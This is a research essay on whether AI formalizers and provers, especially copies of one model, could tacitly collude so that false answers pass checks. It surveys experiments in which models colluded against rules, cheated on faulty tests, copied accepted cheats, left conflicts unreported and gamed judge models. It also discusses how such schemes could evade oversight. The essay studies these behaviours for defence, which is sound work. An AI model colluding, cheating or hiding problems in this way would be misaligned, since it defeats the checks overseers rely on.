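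DeepSeek-R1's reading is understandable, because most people would take "in Tokyo" to mean "at the Tokyo games". Everyday language is full of these unstated steps, and a formalizer has to decide which to allow. *Know Your Limits* (2026) describes the same difficulty in legal reasoning. When the formal version left out bridging assumptions, a solver often classified hypotheses as neutral when language models had said they followed from the text. In another example, the formalization added permissions and return obligations that the contract premise didn't support.

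DeepSeek-R1's translation repeats an axiom, so any prover can prove it, not just a related one. The misleading Goldbach statement didn't require a related prover either.

### How far this carries over to collusion

These results are mildly reassuring about tacit coordination between copies of a model. If GPT-5's first stage had been preparing statements for its second stage to exploit, the second stage wouldn't have needed to openly add the conclusion as an axiom. But the experiment gave neither model an incentive to reach a false answer, so it measured what models do when they get stuck, not what they would do if they were scheming. Each model also worked only with itself, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-5 would have treated DeepSeek-R1's statements differently from its own.

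It is also unclear whether the second stage received the original problem. According to the main text, it received both the problem and the formalization, but the prompt printed in the appendix contains only the formalization. If the appendix is right, the second stage had no original to compare with the formalization, so nothing can be inferred from the fact that it reported no mistranslations.

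Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models, though two studies from 2026 come close. *FaithformBench* took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and used a language model to introduce an error into a copy of each one. It gave both versions to eight formalizers and checked whether the altered steps came out as provable statements. All four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, silently corrected fewer of the errors than the small specialised formalizers. In one example, Kimina, a specialised formalizer, treated an unknown x as a real number when the claim was correct, but as a natural number when a changed figure had made the claim false. The premises then required 3ˣ = 5, which no natural number satisfies, so the false claim became provable. The study used only one prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, so it can't show whether the pairing of formalizer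 and prover matters either.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment on coding tasks that, like GPT-5's second stage, can't be completed honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and in 238 of them they reported the contradictory test that made the task impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 83 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 78. If models behave the same way on proofs, how a prover treats an unprovable statement will depend heavily on which company trained it, and results from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 won't transfer to other families.

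### Crossing two families

To find out whether a shared family matters, someone would have to take a formalizer and a prover from each of two model families and run all four formalizer-prover pairings on the same questions.

Lin and colleagues came close to testing one model in both roles by accident. They ran three open-weight formalizers with two provers, making six pairings. One pairing combined Kimina's formalizer with a prover they had built from a Kimina model. But they report results for each formalizer with the provers combined, and for each prover with the formalizers combined. Kimina's statements had the highest rate of detected errors (6.5%, against 5.2% and 4.5% for the other formalizers), and the Kimina-based prover detected fewer errors than the other prover (3.6% against 4.8%). It's impossible to tell from these totals whether the Kimina-based prover was especially bad at exposing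 Kimina's mistakes. Separate figures for the six pairings would help, although the Kimina-based prover was trained to expose bad statements, unlike most provers.

An invented example shows what the full experiment could find. Suppose both formalizers translate the same 1,000 questions. Formalizer A makes 100 mistakes that would let a false answer through, and formalizer B makes 60. Either prover can prove all of these statements, but it can also report a statement as unfaithful, in which case the system discards it. Prover A reports 20 of A's mistakes and 30 of B's. Prover B reports 50 of A's and 18 of B's. These false answers remain:

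| | Prover A | Prover B |
|---|---|---|
| Formalizer A (100 mistakes) | 80 | 50 |
| Formalizer B (60 mistakes) | 30 | 42 |

The same-family pairs accept 80 + 42 = 122 false answers, and the mixed pairs accept 50 + 30 = 80. Each formalizer and each prover appears once in both totals, so one formalizer making more mistakes or one prover missing more of them can't alone explain the gap of 42. A prover that was worse at catching mistakes in general would accept more from both formalizers, but prover A accepts 30 more of formalizer A's mistakes than prover B does and 12 fewer of formalizer B's. Testing only the same-family pairs would give 80 and 42, numbers that mostly reflect how many mistakes each formalizer made.

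A real experiment would also need a statistical model, because some questions are harder than others. *Verification Mirage* (2026) offers a template. In that study, every model checked every other model's wrong answers to medical image questions, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the study estimated how much more often checkers accepted their own errors. It found a preference beyond general leniency. An experiment on formalizers and provers would instead estimate the effect of belonging to the same model family.

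There are reasons to expect some effect. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compares 24 same-family and 108 mixed-family solver-checker pairs. Checkers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from their own family, and they missed more errors when the two models' solutions were more alike. *AIProver* follows similar reasoning in building its test data. It uses a different model as judge on the grounds that this model wouldn't share the writing model's blind spots, but it doesn't appear to measure whether that is true.

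*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no preference among models for their own writing once it compared all pairings of writer and selector. The earlier studies it surveys found effects ranging from none to a same-family advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A prover might show even less preference for its own family's writing, because it may never consider what the statement means. Sharing a family with the formalizer can matter only if it changes which statements the prover can prove, which answer it picks, or whether it reports a problem.

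A few other choices would decide whether the results meant anything:

- Both provers should receive exactly the same statements, with the lock enforced.
- Each formalizer should translate each question several times. In Kim and colleagues' two-stage runs, GPT-5 gave the same answer all three times on only 72% of FOLIO problems, compared with 94% in one pass. The premise "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" came out as a claim about somebody in one run and about everybody in another.
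- The experiment should also compare the pairings on faithful statements. A prover may simply find its own family's style of Lean easier to work with, in which case it would prove more of the good statements as well as the bad ones.
- Neither family should judge what counts as unfaithful. Questions with known answers help, if someone has audited the answers. For logic problems, *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a check with no judge model, in which a rule-based program derives reference formulas from the sentence and a solver tests whether the AI's translation is equivalent to them.

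It would also have to be large. When Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as formalizer and ordinary models to propose answers, only 0.7–1.2% of the answers that Lean accepted were wrong. Suppose the true rates were 1% for mixed pairs and 2% for same-family pairs. By the usual formula, an experiment would need about 2,300 accepted answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harder questions or deliberately planted mistakes would reduce that number, but planted mistakes would no longer be the ones that the formalizer naturally makes. (How to tell shared failures from chance is a question in its own right, which comes up again with the evidence on independence between families.)

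### Can't see it, or doesn't mention it

Suppose the experiment finds that prover A lets through more of formalizer A's mistakes. Prover A may not recognise them because it shares the misunderstanding that caused them, or it may recognise them and prove the statements anyway. In both cases, the record would show a valid proof and no complaint.

The obvious way to find out is to ask. After the run, researchers could open a separate session with prover A, show it the question and the formal statement, and ask whether the two mean the same thing. With the invented numbers from before, the results for formalizer A's 100 mistakes might look like this:

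| | Reported while proving | Identified when asked | Identified but not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover B | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| Prover A, if it has a blind spot | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Prover A, if it keeps silent | 20 | 70 | 50 |

Prover A lets through 80 false answers whether it misses the mistakes or notices them but doesn't report them. If it misses them, asking it more questions would barely help, and the developers would need a different model to check the statements. If it notices them but doesn't report them, the separate session alone would catch another 50 mistakes.

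A prover's failure to mention a problem wouldn't prove collusion, because it may be occupied with the proof or have nowhere to put a comment. Prover B's gap of 5 shows roughly how often to expect this from an unrelated model, which leaves 45 cases unexplained. Training that rewards finished proofs could still account for many of those without collusion.

The experiment should therefore make reporting as easy as possible. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a pipeline whose proving agents can't change the statement, but can hand a theorem back with a reason if they believe it is false. That option is useful, but it only covers theorems the agents think are false. The statements that matter here are true but differ in meaning from the original question, so the prover would need explicit permission to hand those back too.

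There is good reason to expect models to leave some problems unreported. In the impossible coding tasks, the models that cheated explained the conflict clearly to the user in only 72 of 264 cases (27%). Some of them had edited the test file, which is hard to do without noticing that something is wrong with the test. On the formalizer's side, DeepSeek-R1 similarly wrote down the problem in its reasoning about the Tokyo medals but left it out of its answer.

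The researchers should also word the direct question neutrally. The reversed verdicts of Lin and colleagues' judges showed that a model may spot a mistake only after a hint, so a leading question could make a model that had missed the mistake look as if it had noticed and said nothing. The researchers should hide who wrote the statement, and mix in many faithful statements so that a model that objects to everything doesn't look perceptive.

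A model that deliberately kept quiet about a mistake might also keep quiet when asked, so it would seem to have missed the mistake. One way to test for this is to have a person rewrite the statement in a different style while preserving the mistake. Prover A should still miss the mistake if it misunderstands the mathematics, but it might start reporting it if it had been protecting statements it recognised as its own family's work. This test would not detect a model that protected that kind of mistake whoever wrote it. Researchers would need another test for that, such as checking whether the model finds the same mistake in a task that rewards it for doing so.

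## Can copies of a model coordinate without exchanging messages?

A formalizer and a prover might have no chance to discuss collusion. In the simplest design, the formalizer sends the prover a Lean statement, the prover returns a proof, and they exchange nothing else. To collude, each would have to predict what the other would do.

People can be surprisingly good at coordinating without exchanging messages. Two strangers who need to meet in a city but can't contact each other may both go to the main train station at noon, because each expects the other to think of it. The economist Thomas Schelling described such choices in 1960. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without communicating, because it stands out to all of them.

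### Why the same option stands out to every copy

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two players who each choose a whole number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if the numbers match. Random choices would match 1% of the time. But people tend to choose numbers like 1, 50 and 100, and if they split evenly among those three, they would match a third of the time.

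A language model assigns each possible reply a probability that depends on the model's weights and input. Two copies given the same input therefore assign the same probabilities, although random sampling means they won't always give the same reply. Suppose model A chooses one option 70% of the time and a second option 30% of the time. Two copies of A match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If model B instead chooses the first option 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time, two copies of B also match with probability 0.58, but a copy of A and a copy of B match with probability only 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

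Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, show that this advantage is general. If a and b are the probabilities that the two models give to each option, then

```
(Σa² + Σb²)/2 − Σab = ½ Σ(a − b)²
```

The right-hand side can't be negative, so if copies choose independently, same-model pairs match at least as often as mixed pairs, on average over the two models. This doesn't hold for each model separately, because a model with scattered preferences can match a more predictable model more often than it matches its own copies.

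### A quiz with a forbidden source of answers

Tan and colleagues tested how well copies of a model can coordinate by relying on shared preferences. They gave several copies the same four-question quiz. The answers were random numbers, so no copy could know them from training, and each copy's private notes held only two of the four. The copies ran separately, but they could all read and edit a wiki. The wiki had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could find a missing answer only by guessing the exact title of a page where another copy had written it.

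The instructions forbade sharing answers or using anyone else's, and didn't mention that the other players were copies. The design imitates two incidents from 2026 in which AI agents used an internal package repository and a public wiki as message boards, against their developers' intentions.

In each round, half of the copies have the answer and half need it. Each copy that needs the answer has one chance to collude. It colludes if it reads the answer on a page where another copy wrote it and then answers correctly. The collusion rate is the share of chances that end in collusion. In one game with four copies, two copies needed the answer in each of four rounds, which made eight chances. Two ended in collusion, a rate of 25%. The rate is based on chances instead of games because bigger games offer more chances, which raised the share of games with any collusion to 99% for Qwen3-8B with only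 16 copies.

| Model | 2 copies | 16 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 73% | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 58% | 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24% | 38% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 22% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 3% | 13% |
| Average | 17% | 39% | 56% |

Most of the rise comes from having more opportunities to match. A copy that needs an answer only has to find one copy that posted it. If each posting copy had an independent 20% chance of using the right page, eight of them would give an 83% chance of a match. The measured rates climb more slowly, partly because some copies look under titles that hardly any others use. Tan and colleagues predicted the collusion rates of groups of up to 16 copies from the behaviour of pairs alone, with a median error of 2 percentage points.

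A setup with one formalizer and one prover corresponds to the first column, where rates range from 0% to 34%. But a system that makes several translations and proof attempts for each question gives a colluding model more opportunities, much as a larger group does in the quiz.

The models differ more in how often their copies post an answer than in how often the copies' titles match. Among copies that had an answer, those of Qwen3-32B posted it in only 3–7% of rounds, compared with 86–90% for Qwen3-8B. When copies of Qwen3-32B did write something, they chose the same title fairly often.

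### Rules and capability

Tan and colleagues also ran 14 models in groups of 16, with and without the rule against sharing. Removing the rule raised the collusion rate in eight models, by 7 to 55 percentage points. It made no clear difference in four models and lowered the rate in two, perhaps because the rule had given them the idea. With the rule in force, Gemma 3 27B still colluded 73% of the time when it had the chance, and Qwen3-8B did so 62% of the time.

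Under the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 colluded in 4.5% of its opportunities, and the other three Claude models, Opus 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, never did. These low rates may have different causes. Without the rule, copies of Opus 4.6 settled on the same page, posted everything in their notes and colluded in 55% of opportunities, so they could coordinate, and the rule stopped them. Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rarely used the wiki even without the rule, so it is unclear whether they could have coordinated.

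A low rate of coordination under a rule is therefore weak evidence that a model can't coordinate. If Opus 4.6 were both the formalizer and the prover, the protection would come from its obedience, which overseers can't assume in an untrusted model.

More capable models did not collude more. Tan and colleagues ranked the 14 models by their accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and short reasoning. They found no clear trend without the rule, but with it, collusion fell as accuracy rose. That trend was no longer significant when they left out the four Claude models. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, and the strongest current models weren't tested. The results therefore reflect what models choose with little or no deliberation, and don't show how well a stronger model would coordinate if it reasoned about what its copies would choose.

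### Mixing two models

Adding a second model reduces collusion, as we would expect if copies coordinate through shared preferences. A group of two Qwen3-8B copies and two Gemma 3 27B copies colluded in 29.5% of opportunities, compared with an average of 44.5% for four copies of one model. All 11 mixtures of these two models colluded less than the weighted average of the corresponding single-model groups, though the gap shrank as groups grew and was only 6 percentage points with eight copies of each model.

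Even the 29.5% overstates coordination between different models, because each copy in that group still had another copy of the same model to work with. Qwen copies found an answer only on Gemma's pages in 1.8% of their chances, and Gemma copies found one only on Qwen's pages in 2.5%. Pairs of the same model had collusion rates of 21% and 34%. The cross-model figures are slightly low because they omit cases where both models had written on the same page, but they are still roughly a tenth of the same-model rates.

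That looks like a strong argument for taking the formalizer and the prover from different families. Tan and colleagues' figures for five models complicate it, however. They estimated how often two copies, choosing independently, would pick the same title:

| Pair | Average chance of the same title | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the same model | 37% | 21–64% |
| Two different sizes of Qwen3 | 10% | 3–21% |
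| A Qwen3 model and Gemma 3 27B | 19% | 5–45% |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B come from the same developer and generation, but they matched only 3% of the time, less often than either matched Gemma. Qwen3-32B and Gemma matched 45% of the time, the highest rate for any mixed pair and higher than the 36% for two copies of Qwen3-32B. The estimates for Qwen3-32B are based on few titles, but without that model the averages for the two kinds of mixed pair are still close, at 8% for different Qwen3 sizes and 10% for Qwen3 with Gemma.

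Sharing exact weights mattered a great deal in this game, but having the same developer didn't seem to matter at all. Five models and one kind of choice are far too little to establish a general rule. Still, anyone who relies on mixing models to prevent tacit coordination should measure how often those models make matching choices, rather than judge by who developed them.

### Choosing from a short list

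A page title can be almost anything, so different models can easily choose different ones. They match more often when there are few options. Aharon and colleagues gave language models two sets of multiple-choice coordination questions that researchers had earlier given to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some players just picked an answer, others guessed what a partner would pick, and others tried to match a partner. The score was the chance that two randomly chosen players gave the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choices score about 1.

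The main comparison covered seven models from three developers. When asked to pick an answer without trying to match, the models agreed more often than people did. When trying to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Telling the models to choose the most culturally relevant option closed that gap. Using only models from one family also raised agreement substantially, because their answers varied less.

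More reasoning didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B often reasoned at length about what a partner would choose and then picked the first option in the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. This suggests that the models' agreement comes mostly from shared habits, since a model that could simulate its partner should coordinate better when it has more time to reason.

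A formalizer can mistranslate a question in countless ways, but a few traps in Lean are well known, such as natural-number subtraction that stops at zero and natural numbers that include zero. If a formalizer and a prover both thought of those first, they could choose the same one without exchanging messages, even if they came from different companies.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) separates the similarity that models show by default from the adjustments they make when matching is rewarded, and finds both. The models coordinated extremely well on the same action, but they were worse than people at staying different when the experiment rewarded that. A developer who asks several copies to translate a question independently and compares the results may therefore get much the same translation from each, even if the copies are rewarded for differing.

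### Learning from what others got away with

Copies can follow what they see others have already done instead of relying on first instincts. Tan and colleagues call this precedent. With 32 or more copies, four of their five single-model groups colluded more than results from pairs predicted. For Gemma, pages from earlier play explained the excess. When the researchers showed pairs of Gemma a real page from a 64-copy game, the share of copies that then posted an answer of their own rose from 20% to 63%.

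*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a similar effect in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. They could pass the test only by cheating in a way the instructions prohibited. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether it had passed. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents wrote their own code for the cheat, so they had copied the idea rather than the text.

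Agents were influenced by whether a cheat had been accepted, but also by simply seeing it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw them still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but a single warning reduced that number to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

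Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another team found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Each agent had its own reason to pass the test and found in the record a method and what looked like permission, so the agents didn't need a common plan. A prover that can browse earlier accepted proofs is in a similar position. If some of those proofs are of loose statements, the kernel has already accepted the shortcut. Starting each question with a fresh prover would probably remove much of this effect. After cheating once, 70% of Vaid's agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier cheat. When a new agent took over with only written notes,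 the rate was 39%.

Choosing a formalizer and a prover from different model families may do little to prevent coordination through precedent. Tan and colleagues had three models rewrite the same notes, then showed every version to copies of each model. On average, the copies responded slightly less to notes in their own model's wording than to notes in another model's. A page of examples also influences a model from another company, even if that model would never have thought to write it.

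### Drexler and Yudkowsky on collusion

These experiments bear on an older argument about far more capable systems. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that developers can easily prevent collusion among AI systems that answer questions, even superintelligent ones. He says collusion is fragile when many different systems have conflicting roles, narrow channels of communication and little knowledge of each other's circumstances, and when one system's refusal would ruin the scheme. He thinks developers have practical reasons to build systems this way anyway. For instance, it is natural to have one AI propose answers and several different ones look for faults.

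Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that such arrangements would hold. If 20 systems were much smarter than their overseers and would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other, he considers it hubris to expect that the overseers could set up incentives to stop them, because the systems would look for a way round that the overseers hadn't considered. For example, each system might predict how the others reason, then cooperate with those that seem likely enough to reciprocate. Systems with different goals could still gain from a deal, as long as their goals aren't direct opposites. Humans couldn't join in because they couldn't predict the systems well enough.

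Drexler replies that he claims only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, so examples of arrangements that fail don't refute him. To dismiss the whole approach, a critic would need an argument that collusion is inevitable in every arrangement, with its assumptions spelled out. Yudkowsky doesn't offer a proof and says nobody should expect one. He accepts that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he questions whether such systems could do enough good to matter.

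The two are further apart on diverse groups than on copies. Drexler accepts that copies might support each other's deceptive answers, and he says that for some purposes a designer has to treat them as one source of information. A formalizer and prover with the same weights are therefore a poor example of the kind of system he is defending:

| Condition that helps collusion, according to Drexler | An ordinary formalizer and prover |
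|---|---|
| Few participants | Yes, only two |
| The scheme survives if someone refuses to join | Often, because an honest prover will prove many planted mistakes |
| Similar participants | Yes, if one model fills both roles |
| Free communication | No, if only statements and proofs pass between them |
| Repeated decisions that the participants can observe | Only if they can see earlier results |
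| Shared knowledge of all this | Unclear, and it depends on what the models know about the system |

A different prover would change the third row, but it wouldn't change the second. The developers would also need somebody whose refusal counts.

This also resolves an apparent conflict between Drexler, who says that extra participants can make collusion harder, and Tan and colleagues, who found more collusion in larger groups. In the quiz, a copy needed only one other copy to cooperate, and the rest couldn't prevent this. If three provers each have an independent 50% chance of going along with a planted mistake, it gets through 87.5% of the time when one accepted proof is enough, but 12.5% of the time when all three have to approve the statement. Drexler's advice therefore doesn't support adding provers to a system that accepts the first valid proof.

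### Programs that can read each other

Yudkowsky's idea that systems could cooperate by predicting each other has some support in game theory. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, model collusion as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents can each stay silent about a scheme or report it. With the payoffs from their experiments, the first agent receives:

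| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent stays silent** | 2 | −1 |
| **Agent reports** | 3 | 0 |

A player earns one more point by reporting than by staying silent, whatever the partner does. Two ordinary players therefore both report and get 0 each, although each would get 2 if both stayed silent.

The result changes if each player is a program that can read the other's code before it acts. Consider a program that stays silent if its partner's code is identical to its own and reports otherwise. Two copies of it both stay silent and earn 2 points each. If one player switches to a program that always reports, the codes no longer match, so the other program reports too. The player who switched then earns 0 instead of 2, so neither player gains by switching.

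Requiring identical code is brittle, since a single altered character would end the cooperation. A more flexible program looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its partner will stay silent. If it finds one it stays silent, and otherwise it reports. Two copies of this program will both stay silent if the search allows long enough proofs, even though each seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, by which a formal system that can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true" can also prove the claim. Here the claim is "the program stays silent against its copy". If that is provable, the program will find the proof and stay silent, which makes the claim true. The conditions of the theorem therefore hold, so the claim is provable.

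Language models can't read each other's weights and prove theorems about them, but they may have some information about their partners, such as that they come from the same family. Duclaux and colleagues studied partial information with eight simple programs, varying how much information each had about the other from nothing (0) to its exact identity (1). The programs cooperated when the probability of meeting a partner they would cooperate with was high enough. When the required probability was 80%, every equilibrium at an information level of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. When the required probability was 50%, the threshold was 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information. With no information, the programs were in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

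The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about an unsolved problem in proof length, so they can't be used to estimate where a threshold for language models would lie. The sudden jump is more interesting because it means that a little extra knowledge about a partner could make a large difference. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if both players can change what they do without the other noticing, the outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. So a partner's reputation or model family supports cooperation only to the extent that it reveals how the partner will act this time.

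Copies might also coordinate without reading each other's code. A copy might reason that its partner thinks as it does and will probably make the same decision. With the payoffs above, suppose the two make the same choice with probability q. Staying silent then has an expected value of 2q − (1 − q), and reporting has 3(1 − q), so silence looks better once q exceeds two thirds. Some decision theorists reject this reasoning, arguing that the partner's choice is already fixed and reporting earns one point more either way.

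Tan and colleagues tested something close to this. In one version of the quiz, they told Gemma copies that other instances of the same agent were playing, and in another they stressed that these were copies with the same weights. The second message raised the collusion rate by 18 points in groups of four and by 11 in groups of eight. It added 5 points in pairs, which could have been chance, and little or nothing in groups of 16 or more. Knowing that they share weights can evidently affect how copies behave towards each other, but the effect isn't consistent.

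This assumes a reward for reporting faulty statements. Provers usually get no such reward, so they lose nothing by staying silent and face no dilemma. Rewarding accurate reports would at least give each system an incentive to report, though two copies that predicted each other well enough might still both stay silent.

### From a page title to a planted mistake

The copies in the quiz had to match on only one thing, and their instructions were almost identical. A formalizer and a prover have different instructions, so they won't favour the same choices even if they share weights. They would also have to agree on more, including which questions to cheat on, which false answer to return and how to make it provable.

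Some of this coordination is easier than it sounds because the prover acts second and can read the statement, so it doesn't have to guess which mistake the formalizer chose. The formalizer can also make only one answer provable. In the candy problem, it could change "each child gets 4" to "each child gets 2" instead of dropping the condition. The statement for the answer 6 would then be `6 * 2 = 12`, no other candidate would have a proof, and any competent prover would return 6 without coordinating.

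Tacit coordination matters when a dishonest partner would help a model cheat, but it is difficult for both models to cheat on the same question. Suppose that, to avoid detection, the formalizer and the prover each cheat on one question in 1,000. If they choose the questions independently, they will both cheat on about one question in a million. Their choices would have to coincide far more often for the scheme to be useful, which might happen if certain questions stood out to both.

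The prover could instead exploit every loose statement it receives from the formalizer and report none of them. This requires no prediction, but the prover would also exploit accidental mistakes. At the 1.8% rate that Lin and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol, there would be at least 18 of those in every 1,000 questions. If the prover returned a false answer whenever one of them allowed it, comparing it with an honest prover on questions with known answers would soon show a difference. To avoid detection, the prover would have to tell planted mistakes from accidental ones. Shared weights might help, since a copy may recognise a mistake that it would never make by accident. No published experiment seems to have tested this.

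It is much harder for copies of a model to coordinate on a statement whose false answer has only a long, obscure proof than on a page title. Tan and colleagues cite studies in which models agreed less when they had to settle on one exact scheme for hiding messages or work with an unfamiliar partner.

The pair would also need a shared aim. In the quiz, the aim was obvious because every copy had questions it couldn't answer. In the candy problem, neither system has a reason to prefer 6 to 3. They would need either a common interest created by a reward for accepted proofs or a hidden goal that false answers served. Two copies would share any hidden goals they had, but two models from different companies would need goals compatible enough for a deal and a way to discover that they were compatible.

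Yet the quiz also suggests that models may need little motive to help their copies. A copy that already had the answer gained nothing by posting it, and the instructions prohibited doing so. Copies of Qwen3-8B still posted it in almost nine rounds out of ten.

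## Can training align the two roles without any plan between them?

A formalizer and a prover that can't predict each other can still end up working together if both are trained on the same reward. Rewarding accepted proofs pushes the formalizer toward loose statements, even if it has no aim involving the prover.

The strength of this pull depends on what else the reward includes. Developers can check whether a statement compiles, use a judge model to assess whether it preserves the question's meaning, and test whether a prover can prove it.

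### How Mathesis trains its formalizer

In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a formalizer with all of this feedback in two stages, starting from Kimina's 7-billion-parameter formalizer.

In the first stage, the formalizer writes 14 candidate statements for each problem. A candidate earns one point if it compiles with a placeholder for the proof, and another if a judge model rates it an appropriate translation. Training then makes candidates that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely. The prover is not involved yet, so a loose statement earns no points for being easy to prove.

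In the second stage, candidates that pass both checks go to a prover. If the prover proves one statement of a problem but not another, the formalizer is trained to prefer the proved one. A statement that the judge rejected stays rejected even if it can be proved.

The second stage helped modestly. Yu and colleagues measured the share of problems for which at least one of six candidates compiled and passed LeanScorer, their own meaning check. In LeanScorer, a language model compares each condition and conclusion with the Lean code. The share rose from 67% to 71% on Gaokao-Formal, a set of 495 proof problems from China's university entrance exam, and from 95% to 96% on miniF2F. Provers solved an average of 13% more problems on Gaokao-Formal and 2% more on miniF2F.

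The prover can succeed more often without the formalizer's statements becoming less faithful, because two faithful statements of the same problem can differ greatly in difficulty. One problem was to prove a formula for a factory's profit. Before the second stage, the formalizer expressed total profit as an integral, and the prover failed in all 32 attempts. Afterwards, the formalizer used plain algebra, and the prover succeeded in 28 of 32. Yu and colleagues judged both versions faithful.

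### When altering the question pays

Some invented numbers show when a reward for proofs would favour altered statements instead. Suppose the prover proves a faithful statement 30% of the time and an easier, altered one 90% of the time. The formalizer earns 1 if the statement gets both a proof and the judge's approval, and the judge always approves faithful statements. A faithful statement then earns 0.3 on average. If the judge catches a share c of altered statements, an altered one earns 0.9 × (1 − c), so altering pays when

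```
0.9 × (1 − c) > 0.3,   that is,   c < 2/3
```

Real judges fall on both sides of that line. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 98 expert-labelled statements. Their figures imply that a language model simply asked for a verdict caught about 56% of the wrong statements, while LeanScorer caught about 93%. In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) accepted a statement only if two judge models both approved it. Together, the two judges caught 94% of wrong statements that were almost identical, character by character, to correct ones, but they also rejected 40% of the correct statements.

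Rejecting correct statements weakens the incentive to be faithful. The table combines each judge's measured error rates with the invented proof rates and adds a harder problem whose faithful statement the prover proves only 3% of the time.

| Judge | Reward for altering | Reward for a faithful statement, proved 30% of the time | Reward for a faithful statement, proved 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
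| Language model asked for a verdict | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LeanScorer | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Two judges that must agree | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

With the better judges, the formalizer earns more reward on ordinary problems by stating them faithfully. On the harder problem, it earns more by altering the statement, whichever judge is used, and hard problems are where people would most want a strong prover's help.

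The catch rates are also averages over many kinds of mistake, and a formalizer in training doesn't have to make mistakes at random. If a judge always misses one particular kind, a formalizer that settles on that kind earns 0.9, however good the judge's average is.

Mathesis lets the judge reject a statement before it reaches the prover, which makes the problem rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an altered statement gets past the judge and the second stage compares it with a faithful statement of the same problem. With the same invented proof rates, the prover proves only the altered statement 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7) and only the faithful one 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1). Preferences from such pairs therefore favour the altered statement by 21 to 1.

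### Has anyone measured a drift toward easier statements?

Yu and colleagues ran what seems to be the only published test of whether prover feedback causes this drift in a formalizer. They took 50 problems from each benchmark whose statements had passed LeanScorer. Lean experts judged the statements from before and after the second stage without knowing which were which, and were told to mark weakened statements as wrong. The number of correct statements rose from 35 to 39 on Gaokao-Formal and from 45 to 46 on miniF2F.

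That is some evidence against a large drift, but the samples are small. By a rough calculation, the results on Gaokao-Formal are compatible with anything from a 9-point fall in correctness to a 25-point rise. Yu and colleagues also note that proofs became slightly longer after the second stage, which suggests that the statements hadn't become trivial. This is weaker evidence, because their average leaves out unproved problems. If hard problems became provable, their proofs would enter the average and could raise it even though each statement had become easier.

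In the same test, however, the experts rejected 11 of the 50 Gaokao-Formal statements even after the second stage, all of which LeanScorer had passed. In the earlier test on 98 statements, only about 6% of LeanScorer's approvals were wrong, but those statements came from a different formalizer, Herald. Perhaps training against an automatic judge had taught the Mathesis formalizer to make mistakes that such judges miss. The problems may also have been harder, or the experts stricter. If training is the reason, developers can't rely on a single measurement of how many errors a judge catches, because the judge would catch a smaller share as the formalizer trained.

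Nobody seems to have tried the cruder experiment of rewarding a formalizer for proofs alone and tracking how its statements change, but developers already guard against the worst outcomes. Yu and colleagues give an example of a formal statement that assumes the claim to be proved and has only `True` as its conclusion, and they count any such statement as a failure. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications for programs, gives no reward for such empty conditions, because they could otherwise outscore a meaningful attempt that fails to verify.

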